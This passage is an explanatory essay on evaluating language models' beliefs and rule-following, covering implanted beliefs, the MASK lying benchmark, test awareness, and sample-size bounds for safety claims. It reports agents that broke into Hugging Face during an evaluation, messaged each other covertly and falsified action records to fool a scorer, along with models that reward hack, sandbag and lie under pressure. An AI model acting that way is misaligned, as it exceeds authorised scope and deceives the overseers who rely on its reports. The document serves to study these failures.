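Prompt-conditioned models also kept asserting the claim under push-back less often than ordinary SDF models did. In this test, the user asks about the claim and then insists twice that reliable sources contradict it. On one set of 80 claims, the prompt-conditioned Qwen3-8B still asserted the claim at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

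Sutradhar and Roger then looked for internal signs that the model regards a claim as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words those activations make the model more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count just after the model reads the claim.

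| Model | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| SDF, for the claim in its training | 0.006 | – |
| SDF, for other models' false claims | 0.324 | – |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The SDF models still showed signs of falsity for other false claims, so their low count for their own claim is informative. The prompt-conditioned model is harder to interpret because its signs of falsity had also become weaker outside the tag. For false statements placed directly in the system prompt, its count was about 0.3, compared with 1.74 for the original model. Its counts also didn't predict which claims it would defend against push-back. The training may have made the model less likely to flag falsehoods in system prompts in general, as well as more likely to believe what is in the tag.

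To stop the model citing the tag, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the claim without naming the source. This raised the belief rate to about the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. They warn that this meant training against their own measure, and that the model could learn not to mention the tag without believing the claim any more than before. In one failed run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, so it had little room to cite the source. The lens readings are less open to this problem because the reward didn't depend on them. After the successful reinforcement learning, the more signs of falsity a claim had, the more often the model gave it up under push-back.

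Implanting a claim can also change unrelated beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The average probability of "real" was under 1% in the original model, 34% in models with a single implanted claim, and 12% in the prompt-conditioned model. An evaluator who attributes every false answer to the implanted claim would mistake some of this general credulity for spread from that claim.

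### What an implanted belief does in later training

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth from a model's answers and activations at one point in time. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief also affects what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in a task instead of solving it. Models that learn to reward hack can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, for example by framing a colleague for misconduct. A training prompt that presents reward hacking as acceptable largely prevents this spread to other situations.

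Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents with the same message, that reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. In behavioural tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model expressed this view, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate. Jose and Stastny then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents or the prompt. If the documents had worked like the prompt, the model should have stayed well behaved outside these problems.

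The documents did have a predictable effect when they created a new association. After Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical stances, the model adopted those stances once it learned to hack. They suggest that SDF can add new associations but does not easily override old ones, and that the first set of documents may have strengthened the existing link between hacking and bad behaviour. The kind of content may also help explain the difference, since "reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement, and Slocum and colleagues implanted only factual claims.

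The company would face a similar risk if it trained the ticket rule into its model with documents. The model might state the rule, apply it to new commands and defend it in an argument. But the rule has to override the model's existing habit of doing what users ask. If the company later rewards the model for closing requests quickly, those earlier results are weak evidence that the rule will survive.

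## What coarse attribution gains and loses in safety evaluations

Reporting only what a model did with each prompt would be safer, since attributions can fail in so many ways, but much less useful. Suppose the company wants to test ten rules, each in twenty wordings, with commands sent through five tools. Covering every combination takes 1,000 tests, but only 50 if the company can treat all the wordings of a rule as one.

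A coarse attribution also lets evaluators predict what a model will do with untested wordings. Smolin and Wilder made such predictions for capable models, using framings they had left out of the fitting. Smith and colleagues point out that people rely on predictions like these all the time. For example, a programmer notices that Gemini thinks her project uses one Python tool when it uses another, so she names the right tool in the prompt and tries again. A record of Gemini's past outputs wouldn't have shown her what to change.

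Comparisons between models often need coarse attribution too. Models can react very differently to the same prompt, so an evaluation designed for one model may need adapting before it works on another, as Smith and colleagues warn. The evaluator can then compare the two models' results only if both sets of prompts measure the same belief or rule.

### How many formulations a claim must cover

Whether these gains are worth the risk depends on the claim. A safety report might contain any of these sentences:

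- The model has this dangerous knowledge.
- The model lacks this dangerous knowledge.
- The model follows this safety rule.

Let $F$ be the set of relevant formulations, meaning those that the model is likely to meet or that someone is likely to try on it. Write $K(f)$ if the model reveals the knowledge under formulation $f$, and $R(f)$ if it obeys the rule under $f$. The three claims then have different forms:

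$$\text{has: } \exists f\, K(f) \qquad \text{lacks: } \forall f\, \neg K(f) \qquad \text{follows: } \forall f\, R(f)$$

A model "has" knowledge if at least one formulation of the question elicits it ($\exists$), but it "lacks" knowledge or "follows" a rule only if that holds for every formulation ($\forall$). If a model explains a dangerous procedure when asked in English, it has the knowledge, even if it fails when asked in Portuguese. Coarse attribution therefore does little harm when the claim is that a model has some knowledge, because an evaluator who wrongly assumes that the two languages are interchangeable will still be right about that.

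Coarse attribution is risky for claims that a model follows a rule or lacks certain knowledge, because a single exception can make them false. An evaluator who tests one wording of the ticket rule and reports that the model follows the rule has assumed that no other wording produces an exception, which is most of the claim. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. If dangerous facts behave similarly, an evaluator who asks direct questions and gets wrong answers can't conclude that the knowledge is absent. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

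The mistakes also have different consequences. A developer who wrongly believes that a model has dangerous knowledge may add unnecessary safeguards, while one who wrongly believes that the model lacks it may leave out necessary ones.

A good answer to one phrasing of a question shows that a model can provide a piece of information, but not that it can apply it. Slocum and colleagues' edited models, for example, could often state an implanted claim but not apply it. This matters because "has this dangerous knowledge" sometimes means that the model could guide a person through a whole project, including the parts that go wrong. That claim covers many questions, so one good answer doesn't establish it.

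### Lucky guesses and isolated slips

A correct answer may also be luck. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is poor evidence of dangerous knowledge. But one formulation can include many questions. If the model answers ten questions about the procedure in the same multiple-choice format, the probability of getting them all right by guessing is $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. The model might still have used cues in the options, such as one that is longer and more careful than the rest. The evaluator can check this by showing the model the options without the questions. If it does equally well, the test has not shown any knowledge of the procedure.

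If one violation were enough to refute the claim that a model follows a rule, hardly any model or person would count as following any rule. Models usually sample their answers, so even a very reliable one may occasionally do something odd. A more reasonable claim, which a single slip doesn't refute, is that the rate of violations stays below some limit under every relevant formulation and not just on average.

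Suppose the company's model runs one command without a ticket in 1,000 tests. It may have a 0.1% chance of doing this whatever the wording, or one rare wording, used in 0.1% of requests, may always make it fail. Either way, the company should expect about ten violations in its next 10,000 requests. But if the cause is the wording, an employee who discovers it can get any command approved, as often as she likes. Running the failed test again a few dozen times would usually show which explanation is right.

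The MASK benchmark, which tests whether models lie under pressure, includes a repetition of this kind. Ren and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on most of their models and counted the model as lying if it lied in any of the ten runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, lied on 26.6% of prompts in a single run and on 42.1% over ten runs. If every prompt had carried the same 26.6% chance of a lie in every run, the figure over ten runs would have been

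$$1 - (1 - 0.266)^{10} \approx 0.95.$$

The lies must therefore have been concentrated on certain prompts. If the single run was typical, Claude lied in about 63% of runs on the prompts where it lied at all (26.6 divided by 42.1), so most of these lies weren't isolated slips. But Claude sometimes lied on about 42 of every 100 prompts, and an evaluator who ran each prompt only once would have missed about 15 of those 42.

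### When an inconsistency looks like a lie

For each test of lying, Ren and colleagues start with a proposition that has a blank to fill, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". They ask the model neutral questions about it, with no instructions except to be a helpful assistant. In a separate conversation, a prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a client. Another language model works out how each answer fills the blank, and a program compares the results.

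Counting conflicting neutral answers as "no belief" makes the benchmark less likely to record a lie when a model is only guessing. Suppose a model knows nothing about a yes-or-no proposition and answers at random. Its three neutral answers would agree a quarter of the time, and its statement under pressure would contradict them in half of those cases, so the benchmark would wrongly record a lie 12.5% of the time. If the two indirect questions are included, all five answers would agree only one time in sixteen, and the error rate would fall to about 3%.

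The rule also affects comparisons between models. On MASK, models trained with more computing power lied more often. But small models gave inconsistent neutral answers more often, so they had fewer recorded beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases without a belief, the relationship between computing power and lying weakened, and in the ten-run version it disappeared. The finding that larger models are less honest therefore partly reflects how often each model counts as having a belief.

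In the part of the benchmark where the prompt supplies the facts, as in the scenario with the secret facility under the White House, Ren and colleagues assume that the model believes those facts instead of eliciting its beliefs. This attribution is much coarser than the one they use elsewhere, and they apply it to the kind of case where the model might take the whole situation to be fiction.

As a check, the researchers also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered under pressure, whether its answer was true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases the benchmark had classed as clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This is good evidence that the benchmark identifies statements the model will later label false. It is weaker evidence of lying, because an actor would also say after a play that her lines weren't true.

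#### Several attributions that fit equally well

Smith and colleagues argue that the evidence may not single out one belief even in principle. For example, someone arrives at work without her keycard and says she left it at home. We could attribute to her the belief that it is on the bed, in the bedroom, on a flat surface or in a coat pocket. Several of these attributions may predict everything she does equally well, and there may be no further fact about which is correct.

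An evaluator can often call a statement a lie without settling exactly what the speaker believes, as long as every attribution that fits the evidence makes the statement a lie. If she tells the guard that a colleague has borrowed the card, she is lying on every one of those attributions. Her exact belief matters only if she says something that contradicts some of the candidate beliefs but not others, such as "It's in my coat".

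Cases are harder when the possible attributions also differ about the model's goals. Suppose a model says $p$ when asked neutrally and not-$p$ under pressure. It may believe $p$ and want to deceive. It may want to be honest but have come to believe not-$p$ because of something in the second prompt, as Gemini seemed to when a prompt told it that it was Qwen. Or it may believe $p$ and think that it is writing a story. Smith and colleagues compare this with the study of animals, where biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and so can infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody knows which goals to assume for a language model. A plain conversation also includes no actions to check the model's words against.

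Smith and colleagues give an example of how easily inconsistent behavior can be mistaken for deception. In an early version of a test by other researchers, the user asks a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject, says that a wrong answer will prevent harm, and demands a single letter in reply. A model that normally knows the answer but gets it wrong here appears to be deceiving the user. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then immediately explained that it had done so to frustrate the user's plan. Someone who recorded only the letter would have called this deception. Smith and colleagues think Gemma more likely had conflicting tendencies to refuse and to follow the format instruction, although it might also have been trying to deceive the user and been unable to hide it.

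Wording alone can produce the same appearance. Suppose the company's model correctly says, when asked neutrally, that a request has no approved ticket. A hurried manager then asks, "There's nothing missing from this request, is there?" The model answers "Yes", and the company records a lie. But the model may have meant that yes, something is missing, or it may have misread the negative. The company can find out by varying the wording and the pressure separately:

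| | Plain question | Manager's question |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | Does the model know the answer? | Does the wording cause the error? |
| Pressure | Does the pressure cause the error? | The original test |

If the model gives the wrong answer to the manager's question even when nobody is in a hurry, the company has found a problem with wording. If it answers wrongly under pressure whichever question it is asked, pressure is probably the cause, but it could have changed the model's belief rather than made it lie. The model's actions can help distinguish these cases. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which use tools may be better subjects for research on deception, because their actions can contradict their statements. If the model assures the manager that the ticket is in order but files the request under "approval missing", it is much harder to argue that its belief changed.

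### What a model believes when it "knows it is being tested"

Evaluators sometimes discount a result because the model knew that it was being tested. That phrase merges at least three beliefs: that the scenario is invented, that someone is grading the model, and that its actions have no real effect. In practice these come apart:

| Situation | Is the scenario invented? | Is someone grading? | Are the actions without real effect? |
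|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for a scene about a bank robbery | Yes | No | Yes |
| The company replays last month's requests on a disconnected server | No | Yes | Yes |
| The company reviews the model's handling of live requests | No | Yes | No |
| A researcher runs the White House scenario | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each belief gives an evaluator a different reason for caution. A model that thinks someone is grading it has a reason to behave well that it may lack at other times, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave then. A model that thinks its actions have no effect has less reason to be careful, so its bad behaviour is less alarming. A model that only thinks the scenario is invented may be playing along with what it thinks the user wants.

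Smith and colleagues measured something close to the first of these beliefs. They gave several Google models the system prompts from MASK and asked whether the models would be likely to encounter each one in deployment. The larger and newer models rated most of them implausible. Every model except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than a control set of prompts that real users had written.

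A "no" to this question might mean that the model thinks the scenario is invented, or only that it finds the prompt unusual. To make the question less leading, Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the most likely job of whoever wrote each prompt. It very often answered AI safety researcher or machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. These answers come closer to a belief that someone is running a test. Neither question covers whether the model thinks its actions have real effects. A model that calls a scenario unrealistic when asked also may not have considered whether it was realistic while responding to it.

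More recent evidence comes from an evaluation that OpenAI lost control of in July 2026. The company was testing how well its agents could attack software when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

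The agents discussed the scorer at length, so they clearly believed that they were being graded. They also recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another found exposed credentials, described a massive real security breach and wondered whether it could notify anyone. METR used AI classifiers to scan samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood that Hugging Face was out of scope. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task.

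The agents believed that someone was grading them, but the reasoning METR quotes doesn't suggest that they thought the break-in was harmless. A few hesitated for ethical reasons, and one decided not to take part. So it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack on the grounds that the agents knew they were in a test.

Even the belief that "someone is grading" is too coarse to describe these agents. They expected a scorer to read the record of their actions, and many looked for ways to falsify it. They showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR is unsure why, but the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, developers who monitor such agents should trust the written reasoning more than the record of actions, at least for now.

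The company could test the three beliefs separately by replaying the same ticketless requests under different conditions, such as telling the model that a reviewer will score its log or that the server is disconnected. If the model becomes more careful only when told about the reviewer, its good record under review is weak evidence of how it behaves without review. If it becomes careless when told that the server is disconnected, the company should run its remaining tests on a server that the model has no reason to think is disconnected, with someone ready to block the commands.

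### Refusing a published prompt

Evaluators often test refusals with published prompts. Scheurer and colleagues introduced a well-known scenario in 2023 in which the model is a trading bot called Alpha that receives an inside tip. Company policy forbids trading on such tips, but the firm is under pressure to make money. The researchers found that GPT-4 was willing to trade on the tip and then deceive its manager about it.

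In 2026, researchers used this prompt to test how much a model's refusals depend on the wording. They wrote 200 variants meant to keep the meaning, with 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. They ran the original and each variant 100 times on each model and counted how often the model helped with insider trading.

| Model | Violations |
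|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None under any wording |
| Llama 2 | More as prompts approach the original's length, and still many when they are much longer |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Most near the original's length, fewer when prompts are much shorter or longer |
| Qwen 3 | None for much shorter prompts, about 30% for slightly shorter ones |
| Llama 3 | About 1% for shorter prompts, over 85% for the original |

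An evaluator who used only the published prompt would put Llama 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 at opposite ends of the scale, but would find them almost equal using only short variants. With 100 runs of each prompt, a rate of 85% is clearly not an isolated error.

The researchers suspect that the published prompt got into the training data and came to trigger the behaviour it was meant to detect. The evidence for this is weak. They didn't establish that any model had trained on the prompt, and violations also rose for unpublished variants of similar length. Claude Haiku 3's violations peak near the original's length even though its training data ends in August 2023, about three months before the scenario appeared.

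Prompt length may explain much of the pattern. A much shorter variant may keep the gist of the request but leave out the persona, the office conversation and the pressure to make money. Smith and colleagues also suggest that models may treat this scenario as an instruction to roleplay, and a longer prompt gives them more of a role to play. Isolating the effect of publication would require a new scenario of the same length with the same kind of pressure. All the results also come from a single scenario, so they may not hold for other published prompts.

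Whatever the cause, both of the obvious coarse attributions to Llama 3 are wrong. It refused nearly all the short variants, so we can't say it hasn't learned to refuse insider trading, but its response to the original doesn't fit the claim that it follows the rule against it. The company should likewise judge its model on a sample of formulations rather than one standard ticket test, and keep some of them private.

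### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face shows what an evaluator can miss by describing a goal too coarsely. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the benchmark and said they had broken in to obtain test solutions. After reading the transcripts, METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to want to understand the scorer more than to get answers.

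The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. METR reconstructs what happened as follows:

1. Many agents had impossible tasks. By the benchmark designers' own estimate, the specified vulnerability doesn't give access to the flag in 30% to 40% of cases.
2. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another. Within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task.
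3. From the paper that describes the benchmark, they concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in another way. They were wrong. OpenAI had no such check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks.
4. They therefore looked for ways to fool a check that didn't exist. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly in the hope that data stored there would reveal how the scorer worked.

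METR also had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, and an agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
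| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts hardly separate the top two motives. When GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the labelling, picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Even this split is weak evidence, because METR didn't have time to inspect the labels closely and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. An agent might also have wanted other agents' transcripts because they could show how the scorer worked.

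The agents' actions are better evidence. They already had the flags, and an agent that only wanted the right answer would have submitted one. Before the attack, some agents had also set up scripts to report on the scoring process after the agents themselves stopped running, which could help only other agents.

"The agents wanted to pass the test" is true on either account, and would have been safer to write in July. But it leaves out the false belief that made the agents continue after they had the flags. That belief also explains why they worked so hard to falsify records of their own actions. METR found faked outputs in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small trials. A developer who thought the agents wanted answers might secure the answers and keep trusting the transcripts.

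The coarse description would also mislead a developer about how to fix the problem. Telling the agents that only the flag counted might have removed their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, but they would probably have submitted flags they hadn't earned, and OpenAI would have overestimated their abilities. Removing the impossible tasks would fix more of the problem.

A narrow wish to pass also doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chances. Agents that were running out of budget volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the others. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. Its reasoning suggests that it thought its own chances were already close to zero, so it may have given up little. "The agents wanted to pass" could mean that each agent wanted to pass its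 own task or that all of them wanted the group to succeed.

An experiment could test METR's interpretation. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal model that OpenAI has since deactivated, so METR couldn't run new trials on it. Researchers could instead put two groups of agents running a similar model in a sealed simulation, and give both groups the same impossible tasks and a way to work out the flags. They would tell the first group nothing about the scorer and tell the second, truthfully, that it checks only the flag. If the second group submits its flags and doesn't attack the simulated Hugging Face, the agents' beliefs about the scorer were driving the attack. If it breaks in anyway to look for solutions, OpenAI's first description was closer to the truth.

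## Choosing the grain and wording the claim

How finely an evaluator should describe a model's beliefs or rules depends on what somebody will do with the description. This suggests the following order of work:

1. State the decision that the claim will serve.
2. Say which error would be worse.
3. Fix the formulation family and the scoring rules.
4. Run the tests.
5. Look inside the model if the decision depends on the process behind its answers.
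6. Word the claim no more widely than the tests allow.

### The decision and the worse error

If the company itself writes the ticket rule into the model's instructions and keeps to one wording, only that wording matters, so every trial should use it. If each department writes its own instructions instead, the claim has to cover wordings the evaluators have never seen, and a thousand trials of one wording would hardly help.

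*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from the accuracy it would have across the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Estimates of generalized accuracy have a larger margin of error, because a different selection of questions might have given a different score.

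The company also has to compare its possible errors. The model will run unauthorised commands if the company wrongly concludes that it follows the rule, and staff will go on checking tickets by hand for no reason if the company wrongly concludes that it doesn't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this comparison to set a standard of evidence. Let $L$ be how many times worse it is to wrongly trust the model than to wrongly distrust it. Trusting the model makes sense once the odds that it is unsafe have fallen to $1/L$. If the company starts from even odds and thinks the first error is 20 times worse, it needs evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of 20.

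An evaluation can apply different standards to different commands. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no universal accuracy threshold makes a claim valid, and that assessors should also consider how reversible an error is. The company can recover quickly from an unauthorised server restart, but perhaps not from a deleted database.

### Fixing the family before the tests

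Evaluators vary wording for different reasons. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on which sources appear in AI answers, recommends that researchers specify which variations belong to the target population, which test an invariance and which seek the best performance. For the ticket rule, the target population might be the wordings that departments use. Translations and contrapositives test an invariance, even if no department would write them. A search for the wording that makes the model fail most often has a third purpose. The company shouldn't combine results from the three into one percentage.

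An evaluation also needs to check that its wordings are equivalent. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) checked that 72 prompts kept their meaning by using a language model that had no part in writing them to test for entailment in both directions. This kind of check should catch "If the request has an approved ticket, run the command", which the ticket rule doesn't entail. Since models make mistakes with negation, a person should also check the negated wordings.

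The scoring rules belong in the plan too. For example, the company has to decide whether a run in which the model asks for clarification counts as a refusal. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) describes a case in which changing one rule, while keeping the same observations, moved an estimated effect from about −40 percentage points to zero. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of AI evaluation bodies, recommends defining in advance what a test measures, because the definition limits what evaluators can claim from the results. The guidance covers tests of capability, but the reasoning applies equally to tests of learned rules.

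Before testing its own model, the company can try the family on a model it knows to be faulty, which Kaur calls a positive control. For example, it could train several copies to follow the rule about the word "approved" and count how many fail. It should run the family on sound models too. If 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones fail, a pass divides the odds of a fault by nine. If 85% of sound models fail instead, a pass divides the odds by only 1.5, so it provides little evidence even though the family still catches most faulty models.

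### Twelve wordings with 25 trials each

Suppose the company tests twelve wordings of the rule, with 25 ticketless requests under each. It needs repeated trials because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who take one output per prompt may mistake this random variation for an effect of the prompt. The company also includes requests with tickets, which the model handles normally, so it isn't simply refusing everything. The results for the ticketless requests are:

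| Wording | Refusals | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven wordings, including "Run the command only if the request has an approved ticket" | 275 | 275 | 100% |
| "If the request has no approved ticket, do not run the command" | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| All twelve | 285 | 300 | 95% |

The 95% average doesn't describe any of the wordings, since eleven never failed and the twelfth failed in most of its trials. If all twelve had the same 5% chance of a violation in each trial, the chance of any of them producing 15 or more violations in 25 trials would be less than one in a trillion. So the company has a problem with one wording, and calling the violations occasional slips would be a mistake.

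The figures for individual wordings are rough. Ten refusals in 25 trials are compatible with a true refusal rate from about 21% to 61%, and even a wording with 25 refusals in 25 trials could have a violation rate as high as about 11%. If the company plans to use only the first wording, it should run more trials of that one. Refusals in all of 300 independent trials would lower the upper bound on its violation rate to about 1%.

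### Why the wordings are the sample

A claim about new wordings needs a different calculation. Suppose for the moment that all twelve wordings had passed, and let $q$ be the share of wordings in some larger set that would fail the same test. A wording drawn at random from that set passes with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independently drawn wordings all pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $q$ at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

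$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. The formula gives:

| Independent units, with no failures | One-sided 95% upper bound |
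|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |

If all twelve tested wordings pass, up to about 22% of the wordings in the larger set could still fail. This figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate. If more than 22% failed, all twelve would pass less than one time in 20.

Entering all 300 trials in the formula would give a bound of about 1%, which is far too low for a claim about new wordings, because the 25 trials of one wording aren't independent evidence about other wordings. If every wording either always worked or always failed, the last 24 trials of each would add no information.

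The company's real results are close to this extreme. Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per wording and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials of the same wording. In the company's data $\rho$ is about 0.58, so the divisor is about 15 and the 300 trials contain roughly as much information as 20 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and that evaluators shouldn't put the corrected number into the exact formula. The correction is also no help when every trial succeeds, because the results then contain no variation from which to estimate $\rho$. Counting wordings is safer.

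The right unit depends on the claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a question, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which suits a claim about new questions. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends matching the unit to the claim, for example by keeping whole offices out of the development data for a claim about new offices. A company that wants to predict how the model will behave in a new department should sample departments, since people in one department probably copy each other's instructions.

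One of the company's twelve wordings failed, which raises the upper bound to about 34%. The company can't remove that wording and report eleven passes out of eleven, because it would be removing the wording for having failed. It could prohibit a clearly defined class of wordings, such as those with two negatives, and draw a new sample from the rest.

Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 wordings without a failure, or 93 with one failure. Testing 59 wordings five times each takes 295 trials, no more than the original test. Five trials would catch a wording with a 60% violation rate, like the one that failed, about 99% of the time, but would catch one with a 20% rate only 67% of the time. The company therefore has to decide how low a violation rate it needs to detect.

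Whether a bound of 5% is enough depends on how much worse it is to wrongly trust the model than to wrongly distrust it. A clean result with 59 wordings is about 20 times as likely if no wordings fail as if 5% fail. If those two possibilities were equally likely before the test, the result justifies trusting the model when wrongly trusting it is up to about 20 times as bad as wrongly distrusting it. If it is 100 times as bad, the company needs 90 clean wordings.

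### What random sampling requires

All these bounds assume that the company drew its wordings at random from a defined set. But it chose the twelve by hand and may have picked harder or easier ones than departments normally use. So even if all twelve had passed, the 22% bound would not strictly have applied to the departments' wordings.

To make the formula apply, the company could collect every version of the rule in its departments' current instructions and pick 59 with a random number generator. The result would cover that set, but not instructions that departments write next year, unless the company has reason to think they will be similar.

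It also wouldn't cover an employee looking for a loophole, since she doesn't choose wordings at random and needs only one that works. For claims about people like her, Kaur counts a whole campaign of attempts as a single trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different expert or a new random seed.

### Choosing between true attributions

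If the company only needs to choose instructions, it can base the wording of its claim on these results. But if it also plans to retrain the model under one wording and can't repeat the tests afterward, it should first look for a common mechanism behind the refusals.

Either way, several statements about the model will be true, and the company has to choose between them. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* examines how people make this kind of choice. In its experiment, 41 people watched a player look for keys hidden in boxes and ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use them. The researchers compared the rankings with three properties of a statement:

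- **Accuracy** is the probability that the statement is true, given what the player did.
- **Informativeness** is how much the statement tells a listener who can see the game but hasn't drawn any conclusions from the player's moves.
- **Causal relevance** is how far the player's action depends on the belief. A belief is necessary if the player would have acted differently without it, and sufficient if having it would lead to the action.

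When the player walks to box 1, "The player thinks there is a blue key in box 1" explains the move. "The player believes box 2 is empty" is a poor explanation, even if it is almost certainly true. Causal relevance correlated at 0.81 with people's rankings of such statements, compared with 0.36 for accuracy, 0.43 for informativeness and 0.68 for those two combined. These figures may be somewhat high because the researchers tuned each measure on the same rankings they used to test it. They also concern how people describe a character in a game, so they don't establish how evaluators should describe a language model.

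The criteria are still useful for choosing a grain. Suppose the model refuses a request whose ticket field is blank, and all three of these attributions are true:

- The model believes that the ticket field is blank.
- The model believes that the request has no approved ticket.
- The model believes that something is wrong with the request.

Suppose also that it refuses requests whose ticket field reads "pending", but runs commands for requests that contain spelling mistakes. The first attribution is too fine, because it can refuse a request without believing that the field is blank. The third is too coarse, because it can believe that something is wrong with a request and still run the command. The belief in the second attribution is necessary and sufficient for a refusal in these cases, so that attribution is the one to report. The company can check this by editing one feature of a request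 at a time.

How informative a claim is depends on who reads it. Staff who write instructions need to know which wording failed, while someone deciding whether to retrain the model needs to know what the evaluators learned about the mechanism.

### Three ways to write the result

A claim that is too coarse might read:

> The model has learned the ticket rule and follows it 95% of the time.

A reader could infer that about one in 20 ticketless requests will produce a violation however they are worded, which is wrong for the wording that failed. The reader could also infer that violations are random, so running a check twice would catch most of them. "Has learned" also suggests that the model would follow the rule without instructions, which nobody tested.

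At the other extreme, the company could publish only a list of twelve results:

> Wording 1: 25 refusals in 25 trials. Wording 2: 10 refusals in 25 trials. Wording 3: 25 refusals in 25 trials…

Every entry in the list is true, but a reader who wants to know what to do has to generalise from the entries without help, and may well average the numbers and arrive at the first claim. The list belongs in an appendix, where other evaluators can check it.

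A suitable claim for the company's decision would be:

With each of eleven wordings of the ticket rule in its instructions, the model refused requests without an approved ticket in all 25 trials. When the rule was worded "If the request has no approved ticket, do not run the command", the model ran the command in 15 of 25 trials, so departments should not write their own versions. Before relying on one of the eleven wordings, the company should test it at least 300 times. The evaluators chose the wordings by hand, so the results do not give a failure rate for other wordings. They did not investigate what mechanism produces the refusals.

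A reader can infer from this which wording to avoid, how badly it fails and what to do next, but not that the model is safe with a thirteenth wording or that retraining on one wording will affect the others. "The model follows the ticket rule under the eleven wordings tested" would be a fair short version, as long as the warning about the twelfth appears next to it.

If the company had tested 59 randomly chosen wordings without a violation, it could make a wider claim:

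> None of 59 wordings drawn at random from the departments' current instructions produced a violation in five trials. At 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of the wordings in those instructions would fail the same test.

Both claims assume that the model behaves the same way outside tests. If the company finds that the model does somewhat worse outside tests, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends weakening the claim and stating the direction and approximate size of the difference. If the result reverses, the paper recommends withdrawing the claim about real use and keeping only the claim about test conditions.

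### Signs of a badly chosen grain

Someone reading another evaluator's report can look for these signs:

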